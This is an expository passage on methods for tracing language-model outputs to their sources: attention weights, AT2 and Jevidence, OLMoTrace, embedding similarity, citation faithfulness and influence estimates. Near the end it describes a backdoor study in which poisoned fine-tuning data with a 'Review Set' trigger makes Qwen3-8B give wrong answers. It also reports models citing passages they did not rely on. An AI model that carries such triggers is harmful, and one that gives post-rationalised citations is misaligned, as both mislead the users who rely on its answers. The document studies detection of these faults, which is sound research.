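A real model has many heads, so anyone reading its attention weights has to decide how to combine them across heads. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter et al., 2026) reports that Google's Gemma-4-31B has 320 heads in only the layers that can draw on the whole prompt. Its other attention layers reach back only 1,024 tokens. Some layers in recent Qwen models use linear attention, which has no such weights to read. Averaging over heads can hide effects that cancel out. If two heads each give a passage a weight of 0.5, and one adds 2 to the logit while the other subtracts 2, the average weight is 0.5 but the combined contribution is zero.

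After the first layer, the numbers at a position no longer describe only the token there. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin.", the numbers at the full stop can include information about Texas and Austin by the time a later layer uses them. A large attention weight on the full stop might then reflect the model's use of the whole sentence, but a heat map would highlight only the full stop.

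The first token is an exception because it has no earlier tokens to draw on, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Yet in Llama and other widely used models, it frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern to softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and to the first token always being available to receive the leftover weight. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) also found sinks on full stops, colons and line breaks. So a large weight on a full stop may mean that it carries a sentence's content or that the head had no useful information to pass on.

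The value at the first token is usually small, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports, so a large weight there adds little to the output, but it reduces what the head takes from the other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats the sink as a gate. If the first token gets a weight of 0.9, only a tenth of the usual mixture gets through. Removing the token can make a model much worse, according to research cited in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

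Leaving the sink out of a chart of document shares can hide how little a head passed on from the documents. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token (the sink), 0.08 to one document and 0.02 to another. Rescaled without the sink, the documents' shares become 80% and 20%.

Two experiments show that raw attention weights can reveal little about a model's behaviour. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a particular word, and sometimes it used the word anyway. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the average weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five texts inserted into a malfunctioning model's context. Only one text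 affected behaviour, and it wasn't the one that received the most attention. The comparison used 36 matched cases and averaged the heads of a single layer, so a better combination of heads might have predicted the effect.

Changing attention gives stronger evidence than reading its weights. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) blocked attention from the answer options of multiple-choice questions to the preceding passage. Accuracy fell by 26.8% on average, so the models relied on that attention. The size of the weights would not have established this.

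### The dispute of 2019

Early debate about attention as an explanation mostly concerned models much simpler than today's. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. These networks process a text word by word, and they did tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word (leave-one-out). For film reviews, attention had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, none of the averages exceeded 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

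Jain and Wallace then kept everything else in the network fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a large weight. They found a pattern that put the weight on "was" instead, and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction for that review by a median of only 0.006. They found very different patterns that gave nearly the same output for many other texts, and argued that a heat map of the original weights could not show why the network made its prediction.

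Mixing between positions is a likely explanation. A recurrent network's numbers for "was" can contain information from the surrounding words, including "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected this too. When they replaced the recurrent part with a simpler one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients for film reviews rose to about 0.65. There were also exceptions among the recurrent networks. For example, when a hospital record contained clear signs of diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction.

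Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed what the alternative patterns showed. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for a new pattern separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

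They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They trained networks that gave every word the same weight. On one news task, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (1 is perfect), so that task could reveal little about attention. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Different random starts.** They trained the same network eight times to see how much the weights varied by chance. For patients without diabetes the weights varied a lot anyway, which made the alternative patterns there less remarkable.
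- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.503 with an adversary's.

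The last test is the best evidence that the original weights were not arbitrary, although on a task about anaemia the adversary's weights worked just as well. The test shows that the weights pointed to words useful for the task, but not how much the original network's prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches what the network did. They concluded that, given their own adversaries, anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights should be cautious.

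The correlations matter more than the alternative patterns for a claim about removing a source, because leaving out a word tests whether the output depends on that word, while changing the weights only tests whether it depends on them. Neither side disputed the correlations.

### Learning which heads to trust

More recent work doesn't treat the weights as an explanation but uses them as data from which to predict the effects of removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced a method called AT2 that gives each head its own coefficient:

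score of a source = sum over all heads of [ coefficient of the head × attention from the answer to the source ]

Suppose passage A gets a weight of 0.3 from the first head and 0.1 from the second, while passage B gets 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks B higher. If only the first head's weights predict the effect of removing a passage, AT2 might learn coefficients of 4 and 0 for the two heads. A would then score 1.2 and B 0.4, which reverses the ranking.

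In one of the paper's examples, the small model Phi-3.5-mini listed a player's field goals in an American football game as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One attention head gave large weights to those three numbers in the match report, while two others gave them to seemingly unrelated words. The average weight over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding each token with probability one half. They then fitted the coefficients so that the scores best predicted the changes in the answer's log-odds. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the weights. ContextCite and similar methods need at least 32 runs per answer for comparable accuracy, so AT2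 saves computation after roughly 2,000 answers.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted removal effects about as well as methods that ran many ablations for each answer, even though average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task. In a test with several retrieved passages, most of them irrelevant, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the model's answers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to regions of an image.

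These results count against the claim in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) that attention weights cannot detect citations added as rationalisations after the model has answered from memory. The paper reports that such citations make up as many as 57% of those in current retrieval systems. Its warning is fair for raw weights, but coefficients trained on removals should do better.

AT2 also has limits that more training examples would not remove. Like ContextCite's weights, its scores are additive, so they can't represent duplicate documents accurately. Attention also reflects every continuation to which the model gives substantial probability. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably draws on tokens relevant to both, so a passage about dogs may score highly for the answer "cat".

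### Retrieved evidence in longer documents

Cheng and colleagues adapted AT2 to System One models, which are language models turned into classifiers. Such a model receives a document, a question and a set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Their method, Jevidence, learns from leave-one-out scores for about 45,000 questions, or roughly 424,000 model runs. It uses attention from the last position in the prompt and from several positions just before it.

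They tested it on 3,279 questions about contracts, financial reports, medical studies and other documents. The median prompt had 1,190 tokens and the longest had 8,186, so the results don't cover the much longer prompts that many current models accept. For each question, people had marked the passages that supported the correct answer. The table gives the average for eight models:

| Method | How often the top-ranked passage was one that people had marked |
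|---|---|
| AT2, adapted to classifiers | 46.8% |
| AT2, using only layers that reach the whole prompt | 56.0% |
| The same layers, trained on leave-one-out scores | 63.1% |
| The same, but reading the positions before the last one | 83.5% |
| Jevidence, reading both | 85.4% |

Jevidence adds only 2–7% to the time a Gemma-based model needs for its decision. Leave-one-out took 33–36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 runs took 68–88 times as long. But ContextCite was more accurate on two of the eight models, and Jevidence can be sensitive to its settings. On financial reports, one Qwen-based model's result rose from 69.3% to 93.5% when Jevidence read seven earlier positions instead of eight. Raw attention was even less dependable. A plain sum of attention over the last four positions ranked a marked passage first in 76.4–86.5% of cases on the Gemma models but 12.6–45.3% on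 the Qwen models.

The test rewards corroborative attribution, which Cheng and colleagues set out to provide. It doesn't measure how well the scores predict the effect of removing a passage. Jevidence usually found the marked evidence more often than leave-one-out, the measure it was trained to predict. The two were about equal when removing a single passage could substantially change the prediction. Jevidence did better when the document contained duplicate evidence or the model didn't need the document to answer, the situation that Trinh and colleagues studied.

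Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues separates the two purposes more clearly. They asked models whether a proposed figure was the correct answer to a question about a financial report, and proposed the right figure, a wrong one or just the letter x. Jevidence found the supporting passage about equally often in all three cases, but leave-one-out did much worse with the wrong figure or the x, in some cases by 60% or more. Jevidence also often found the right evidence when the model's decision was wrong. That helps someone who wants to correct the decision, but someone investigating the error could mistake the highlighted passage for its cause.

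Leave-one-out still requires a lot of computation for long prompts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out effects with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required, not the prompt's length. Their method fades tokens out by adjusting the attention scores, then uses gradients and random combinations of tokens to estimate what full removal would do. The method's accuracy guarantee holds only if the model's response meets a mathematical condition called stability, which limits how strongly tokens can interact. They found behaviour consistent with that condition in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and tested the method on a small retrieval task.

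## Matching outputs to sources that resemble or support them

Many attribution tools take a finished output and search a collection of documents for the same words, for text with a similar embedding, or for statements that support what the output says. Unlike ablation, gradients and attention weights, this search does not require running the model or looking inside it. It is quick, and users can open the results and read them.

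A page that the model never processed can match an output as closely as a page it trained on. Suppose a chatbot writes "The diameter of the moon is 3,475 kilometers", and tomorrow an astronomy club publishes a page containing that sentence. The words match, the embeddings match and the page supports the claim, but it can't have influenced an answer that came first. Searching only the training data would exclude the club's page. But if thousands of training pages contain the sentence, they will all match, and this doesn't show which of them the model learned from.

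### Searching for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and the tool keeps only the longest version of each match.
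2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in one test, keeps 23 matches.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
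5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the answer, giving rare words more weight.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the training data in advance, so the software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

A highlighted phrase is certain to appear in the training data, which most attribution tools cannot guarantee, but the match does not show where the model learned it. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo Baggins shouts the same words in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the model could have learned them from many other pages.

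Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents "as having a causal effect on the LM output", or as citations or supporting evidence for it. Yet elsewhere they say their approach relies on the heuristic that training examples with overlapping wording are likely to be influential. That is plausible, but their evaluation measured relevance. An expert rated the documents in 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top document averaged 1.90. A document can be on topic without having affected the answer, so these ratings don't show whether the heuristic holds.

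The ten-document limit also matters to anyone looking for their own work in the results. If a phrase occurs in 4,000 training documents, the tool shows only ten of them, and the publishers of those ten have no better claim to the phrase than the publishers of the other 3,990.

Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match in two, leaving short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower at ranking the true source near the top.

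### When a match is strong evidence

Long copies are very unlikely to be coincidental. Suppose a model that had never encountered a text could still predict each next token correctly half the time. It would reproduce a given five-token phrase in about 3% of attempts, but a given 200-token passage only about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. If a chatbot reproduces several paragraphs of a novel, the model has almost certainly memorised the text or received it in the prompt.

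This establishes that the wording came from somewhere, but the matching page may only share an origin with the output. A newspaper's page and a chatbot's answer could both reproduce the same agency report. Someone who wants to name a particular page needs to check several other things:

- Was the passage in the context? The model may have copied it from the user's prompt or a retrieved document, which the system's logs should show.
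- Was the page in the training data, and did it contain the passage at the time?
- Is the passage predictable? A model could produce an alphabetical list of the American states without having memorised any particular page.
- Do other copies exist? If they do, a typing error or an invented detail that occurs in only one copy can help to identify which one the model learned from.

Worledge and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion for memorisation, under which a training source must both match the output exactly and be highly influential in producing it. An exact match can still fail the second condition. If the training data contains 50 copies of a poem, for example, removing one will probably not change the output.

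### Embedding similarity and the choice of encoder

Software can find paraphrases by comparing embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), both lengths are 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A score of 0.96 describes the angle between two lists and, like the scores from Steerling-8B, isn't a percentage of anything.

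Which sources match an output depends on the encoder, the model that turns each item into a list of numbers. If a generator draws a bird in charcoal, one encoder might reasonably place the drawing near photographs of birds, and another near charcoal drawings of other things.

Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, compared encoders on generated images whose origin they partly knew. They trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, slightly further on one photograph of an object or a few pictures in one style. They did this more than 18,000 times and generated over 4 million images. For each test image, they mixed the added training pictures with a million others from a large public collection of web images and ranked them all by similarity to the test image.

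For objects, the six encoders put the added photograph among the top ten results for 19–55% of the generated images. For styles, their top ten results included 17–23% of the added pictures. Random guessing would have succeeded about 0.001% of the time, so similarity contained information about origin. An encoder built to detect copies did poorly, and one built to describe style did worse than several general-purpose encoders, even on styles.

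Wang and colleagues nonetheless say that assessing visual similarity is "not equivalent to attributing data influence". They improved the encoders by training an extra layer on pairs of added pictures and generated images, then converted the similarities into percentages. In one example, calibrating the conversion raised the top training image's score from 0.0002% with the default settings to 34.4%, although its similarity to the generated image had not changed.

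These percentages estimate how likely it is that a candidate was one of the added pictures, not how much of the generated image came from it.

The test is also easier than tracing an image from an ordinary generator, because the extra training was designed to give the added pictures a strong effect. To see whether the results carried over, Wang and colleagues trained generators on larger sets of unrelated photographs. Encoders that did well on the original test usually did well again with up to 100 photographs (correlations of 0.79 to 0.89), but the correlation fell to 0.10 with 1,000. A good result on the original test is therefore weak evidence of how an encoder would perform on a training set of hundreds of millions of images.

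A follow-up, *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), found that similarity matching sometimes confused sources of style with sources of objects. Its method, which has the model unlearn the generated image, did about as well as similarity matching on objects and significantly better on artists' styles.

Music can be similar in even more ways. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) developed a search for approximate matches in generated audio and validated it in a listening study. A listening study is the right way to test whether the matches sound alike, but it can't show which recordings a model learned from. *ARIA* (2026) objects that existing methods for tracing training data give each song a single number, which doesn't show which aspects of the music are involved. Two tracks might share a melody, a singer's tone or a drum pattern, and these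 can matter differently in a copyright dispute.

Matching by similarity can also miss sources, since a source can affect an output without resembling it. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) argues that music generators learn from their training data through relations that similarity doesn't capture. A generator might learn how to end a phrase from thousands of songs that sound nothing like the track it produces.

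*AI-tribution* (2026), a study with 26 users, presented similar songs as influences. Calling them "songs that sound like this one" would have described the evidence without making a causal claim.

### Similarity as the effect of an artificial update

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues prove that similarity equals the exact effect of a particular training update to a simple model. The model has a fixed encoder, φ, which turns an item x into a list of numbers. A linear readout then multiplies each number by the corresponding weight in a list, w, and adds up the products: f(x) = w·φ(x).

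1. Take a training item x and define an artificial loss, −f(x), which gets lower as the output for x gets higher.
2. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is −φ(x). One training step of size η therefore changes the weights from w to w + ηφ(x).
3. For a query q, the output changes from w·φ(q) to w·φ(q) + η × φ(x)·φ(q).

The change is exactly η × φ(x)·φ(q). Since η is the same for every training item, ranking items by this change is the same as ranking them by φ(x)·φ(q), which is the cosine similarity if the vectors φ(x) and φ(q) all have length 1.

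However, the artificial loss always raises the output for x, whereas real training moves the output towards a target. Suppose the similarity between x and q is 0.96, the step size is 0.1, and the model currently outputs 0.7 for x. A developer using half the squared error as the loss would get quite different effects depending on the target:

| Update | Change in the output for q |
|---|---|
| Artificial step | +0.096 |
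| Real step, target of 0.7 | 0 |
| Real step, target of 0.2 | −0.048 |

Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for a training example x that is similar to a query q. If the target for x is 0.7, the output is already correct and the model learns nothing from x. If the target is 0.2, training on x lowers the output for q. The similarity between x and q is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the target. This may be why similarity did little better than chance when Li and colleagues used it to find mislabelled training examples.

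Real training also changes the encoder, lasts for many steps and includes other examples that pull the weights in other directions. More importantly, the derivation does not require x to have been in the training data, so anyone can calculate the effect of the artificial step just as exactly for a page written after training ended.

### Similar topics and supporting facts

A similarity search may return a page on the right topic that lacks the fact in question. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a test for this at Microsoft, described in *DataDignity* (2026). They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about nonexistent people, places and things, then further trained nine open models on the text. They asked each model short questions about the articles and tested whether various search methods could find the article behind each response.

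The collection also included altered versions of the articles. Some paraphrased the original, and others placed the same facts in a different setting. A third kind, "anti-documents", kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. If an article gave the year an imaginary bridge opened, its anti-document might describe the same bridge without the year. The researchers also disguised some questions, for example by presenting them as role-play or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

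The table shows how often a correct version appeared in the top ten results, averaged over the nine models and five ways of asking:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best of eleven standard text searches | 37.3% |
| SteerFuse, which adds a comparison with the model's internal numbers | 42.3% |
| ScoringModel, trained on known pairs of responses and articles | 52.2% |

ScoringModel also uses cosine similarity, but between embeddings that the researchers trained to bring each response close to its supporting article and push it away from the anti-documents. It beat the best standard search in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question type. The researchers tested it on articles held out of its training, so it had not just memorised the answers. Still, it failed to put a correct version in the top ten almost half the time, even though the collection was much smaller than real training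 data.

The paper says it aims to find the documents that best support a response, and it treats influence as a separate causal question. In this test, the documents that support a response are nearly the same as those that influenced it, because a model could hardly have learned about an imaginary bridge anywhere else. Using an invented subject provides a known answer, but it removes the main difficulty with real topics, where many pages support the same fact. Even here, a method gets credit for finding any version that contains the fact, so it doesn't have to identify the one the model learned it from.

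### Judging whether a source supports a claim

The "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues requires a person to read the source. Many researchers now use other models for this. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to split long answers into self-contained claims, each linked to the document cited for it. The researchers cut each document into segments of 512 tokens, retrieved the most relevant ones, and used a second model to check whether any of them implied the claim. They calculated precision, the proportion of citations that support their claims, and recall, the proportion of claims with full support.

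The judgment depends on how strictly the software defines a match. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scores claims and citations using embedding similarity, GPT-5.4 ratings of support and relatedness from 1 to 5, and human judgments. Support and relatedness need separate ratings because "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge did not open in 1931" are closely related but contradict each other. Their embeddings may well be close too, so embedding similarity alone is a poor test of support.

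Some evaluations check only whether the system cited the expected document. *ProvenAI* (2026) compares titles by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both. Its looser setting accepts a score of 0.34, so "Texas History Museum" would match "History of Texas" because they share two of four words. A stricter rule can reject citations that do support the answer. *Cite Pretrain* examined short answers from its best model and found that 7% cited a document that supported the answer but wasn't the one in the answer key. Another 6.2% cited the right document but gave the wrong answer.

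Once software has matched claims to sources, it can count them. As with ProRata's percentages, the result depends on who gets credit for shared claims, but it also depends on what happens to claims that match no source. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Two match only source A, two match only source B, four match both, and two match neither. A's share can then be 40%, 50% or 60%:

| Rule | A's share | B's share | Total |
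|---|---|---|---|
| Split shared claims equally and count all ten claims | 4/10 = 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Split shared claims equally and ignore unsupported ones | 4/8 = 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Give each source full credit for shared claims and count all ten | 6/10 = 60% | 60% | 120% |

Other defensible rules widen the range. A gets 75% if the rule gives full credit for shared claims and ignores unsupported ones. It gets 20% if the rule counts only the claims that would lose their support without A, which is a leave-one-out score for support. The 40% in the first row is the Shapley value of the same quantity. Readers who know these terms might wrongly assume that something was removed from the model's prompt or training data.

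A's share also depends on how the software divides the text into claims. If it treats "The bridge opened in 1931 and cost £2 million" as two claims instead of one, and only A supports them, the answer has eleven claims and A's share under the first rule rises to 45%.

### Citations in AI search

Chatbots that search the web could avoid some of this uncertainty by recording which pages they opened and citing the ones they relied on, but many of their answers have had no citations. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analysed about 14,000 answers that models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave in March and April 2025. About 30% cited nothing. The rate was 25% for GPT-4o and 92% for Google's Gemini models. These products have changed a great deal since then, so the figures show how much systems can differ but may not reflect what any company does now.

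The study also measured an "attribution gap", the number of relevant websites a model visited minus the number it cited. A model that visits ten relevant websites and cites three has a gap of seven. The study treats a large gap as a sign that a model has exploited content without credit, but the gap doesn't show whether the uncited websites affected the answer. Nor does a gap of zero show that a model credited everything it drew on. In 15.6% of the answers, the model visited no websites despite being in search mode, so those answers presumably drew on what it had learned in training.

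When citations appear, they may name the wrong publisher. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, and sometimes invented links. A copied article supports a claim as well as the original does. It may also be the page the chatbot retrieved. The citation then correctly identifies the text in the prompt but omits the newspaper that did the reporting.

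### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also name a document that was in the model's context and causally affected the statement.

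They illustrate this with a model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If it produced the answer without the document and then found one that matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text either way. Some systems write the answer first and then search separately for supporting pages, so their citations can't be faithful in this sense, however accurate they are.

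Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite documents. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage for it in 57% of cases if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random passage.

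Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a comparison without the planted words. The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Without the planted words, the model cited all of these passages, because the researchers had chosen them for having been cited. The model also cited 79–90% of them somewhere in its new answer when the words were planted, but given the comparison, this high rate does not show post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues made no such comparison, so their 55% may include some citations that the planted phrase did not cause.

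When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The comparison rate here is zero by design, since removing the planted words restores the original prompt. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

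Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The rewards depended on the answers, so citing the right passage did not increase them. To keep the comparison fair, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might behave differently when they run their own searches.

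These experiments show that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but not that the model ignored the documents when it produced the answer. It might have used the article about Ledger both times and only chosen the wrong label at the end. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage now contains the words of the claim, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often that applies. Conversely, a model that answers from memory and reliably attaches the best supporting passage would pass the test. The 14% therefore measures how often this trick works, and the proportion of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

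A more direct test is to remove the cited document and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* does this and reports the result separately from whether the answer is right and whether the citations match the expected documents. But as in the pandas example, a model that used the document could still give the same answer from memory once it is removed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers have to look inside the model, and uses activation patching to find the attention heads and layers that influence its citations. Intervening on them significantly improved citation accuracy when the prompt contained several documents. This is good evidence that those parts help determine which document the model cites, but the fact in the answer may have come through other parts.

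## Checking whether a score measures what is claimed

Two auditors can trace the same answer from the same model and rank the training sources differently without either making a mistake, because their scores may estimate different quantities. For example, one might rank a newspaper article first, while the other ranks it 400th and puts a forum post first.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues define the estimand by fixing three things, which together make up the influence specification:

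- the behaviour to measure, such as the loss on the whole answer or the logit of one word in it
- the change to the source, such as removing it or giving it more weight
- the process that turns this change into a new model, such as full retraining or one further training step

The influence of source k on output q is then:

influence(q, k) = average of [ behaviour of the changed model on q − behaviour of the original model on q ]

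Suppose the loss on an answer is 0.7. If retraining without a particular article raises the loss to 1.2 in one run and 1.0 in another, removing the article has an influence of 0.4, averaged over the random choices in training. If one more training step on the article lowers the loss to 0.69, that step has an influence of −0.01. Both numbers describe the article's influence on the answer, but the article could rank high on one measure and low on the other.

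Li and colleagues sort the usual scores in these terms:

| Score | Behaviour | Change to the source | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any | Remove it | Retrain |
| Influence function | Loss | Give it very slightly more weight | Let the parameters settle again nearby |
| TracIn | Loss | Give it more weight | Add up the effects of steps during training |
| Product of gradients | Loss | Give it more weight | Take one further training step |
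| Similarity | Output of a simple model with fixed embeddings | Give it an artificial loss | Take one training step |

For the gradient methods, loss is only the customary choice, and an analyst can substitute another behaviour.

If two methods share a specification but disagree, at least one has an approximation error, although the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are accurate, because both may make the same error.

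### Rankings that differ without any error

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues used their simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could compute the effects almost exactly. In each run, they trained it on 20,000 pictures and ranked 1,000 candidates by their influence on each of 1,000 queries. They changed one part of the specification at a time. The table shows how often two rankings put a pair of candidates in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50% of pairs.

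| Part that differed | The two versions | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, and margin over the strongest rival answer | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss, and logit | 70% |
| Change | Removing a picture, and giving it more weight | 89–99%, depending on the weight |
| Process | One training step, and five | 98% |
| Process | One training step, and letting the parameters settle again | 52% |

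A higher logit usually makes an answer more likely, but the probability also depends on the logits of the other possible answers. Suppose "coat" and "shirt" are the only options. If a training step raises the logit for "coat" from 5 to 6 and the logit for "shirt" from 4 to 7, the probability of "coat" falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

The two rankings in the last row are almost unrelated overall, but about 19 of the 50 highest-ranked pictures appear in both, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Two auditors who compared only their top results might therefore think their methods broadly agreed.

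Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave much the same order as ranking them by the effect of extra weight in the clothing classifier, but the two rankings had almost no correlation in a small neural network trained on photographs. For such a network, showing that extra weight on an example changes an answer is poor evidence that the answer depended on the example being in the training data.

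Li and colleagues then kept the specification fixed and compared gradient estimates with exact effects. The estimates for the loss got worse as the change grew, but those for the logit stayed accurate after a single training step because this classifier's logits are linear in its parameters.

### Choosing the behaviour to measure

Li and colleagues could not compute exact effects for larger models, so they planted faults in the training data and tested which scores could be used to find them. Their main measure was average precision, which is 1 if every faulty example ranks above all the others and close to the proportion of faulty examples in the data if the ranking is random.

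One test used 45,000 photographs, a fifth of them mislabelled. Measuring the logit instead of the loss raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602, but lowered that of LiSSA, which approximates the influence function, from 0.535 to 0.421. So no single choice of quantity to measure suits every method.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ScienceQA, a collection of science questions with worked explanations. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation taken from a different question. Scores based on the answer's logit or margin identified the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the explanation's loss reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation's loss worked better for the mismatched explanations, where the product of gradients reached 0.596 with that loss and 0.242 with the answer's margin. Someone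 who asks what influenced "the response" without choosing a part of it may therefore find one kind of fault and miss the other.

The hardest test used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. In 500 poisoned training examples, the question had the heading "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 harmless look-alikes had the same kind of note, but with the heading "Practice Set" and the right answer. The remaining 4,000 examples had no note. After training, Qwen3-8B gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both the "Review Set" heading and the note. It answered about 94% of questions correctly on the two kinds of ordinary question used for comparison.

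TracIn found the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.872 when it measured the answer's logit and 0.481 when it measured the loss over the whole response. A poisoned response contained a normal explanation followed by one wrong letter, so the loss averaged that letter with many ordinary words, which is a likely reason for the lower precision.

Comparing the model's internal representations, without gradients, scored 0.492. It also placed 21.2% of the harmless look-alikes among its top 500 examples, compared with 10.2% expected from random choice. The look-alikes resemble the poison in wording, and similarity doesn't measure whether the training answer was right. In the earlier test with wrong answers, Li and colleagues combined similarity with how the training example pushed the model's output and which part of the output the query concerned. Average precision rose from 0.100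 with similarity alone to 0.984, so the representations did contain enough information to find the faults.

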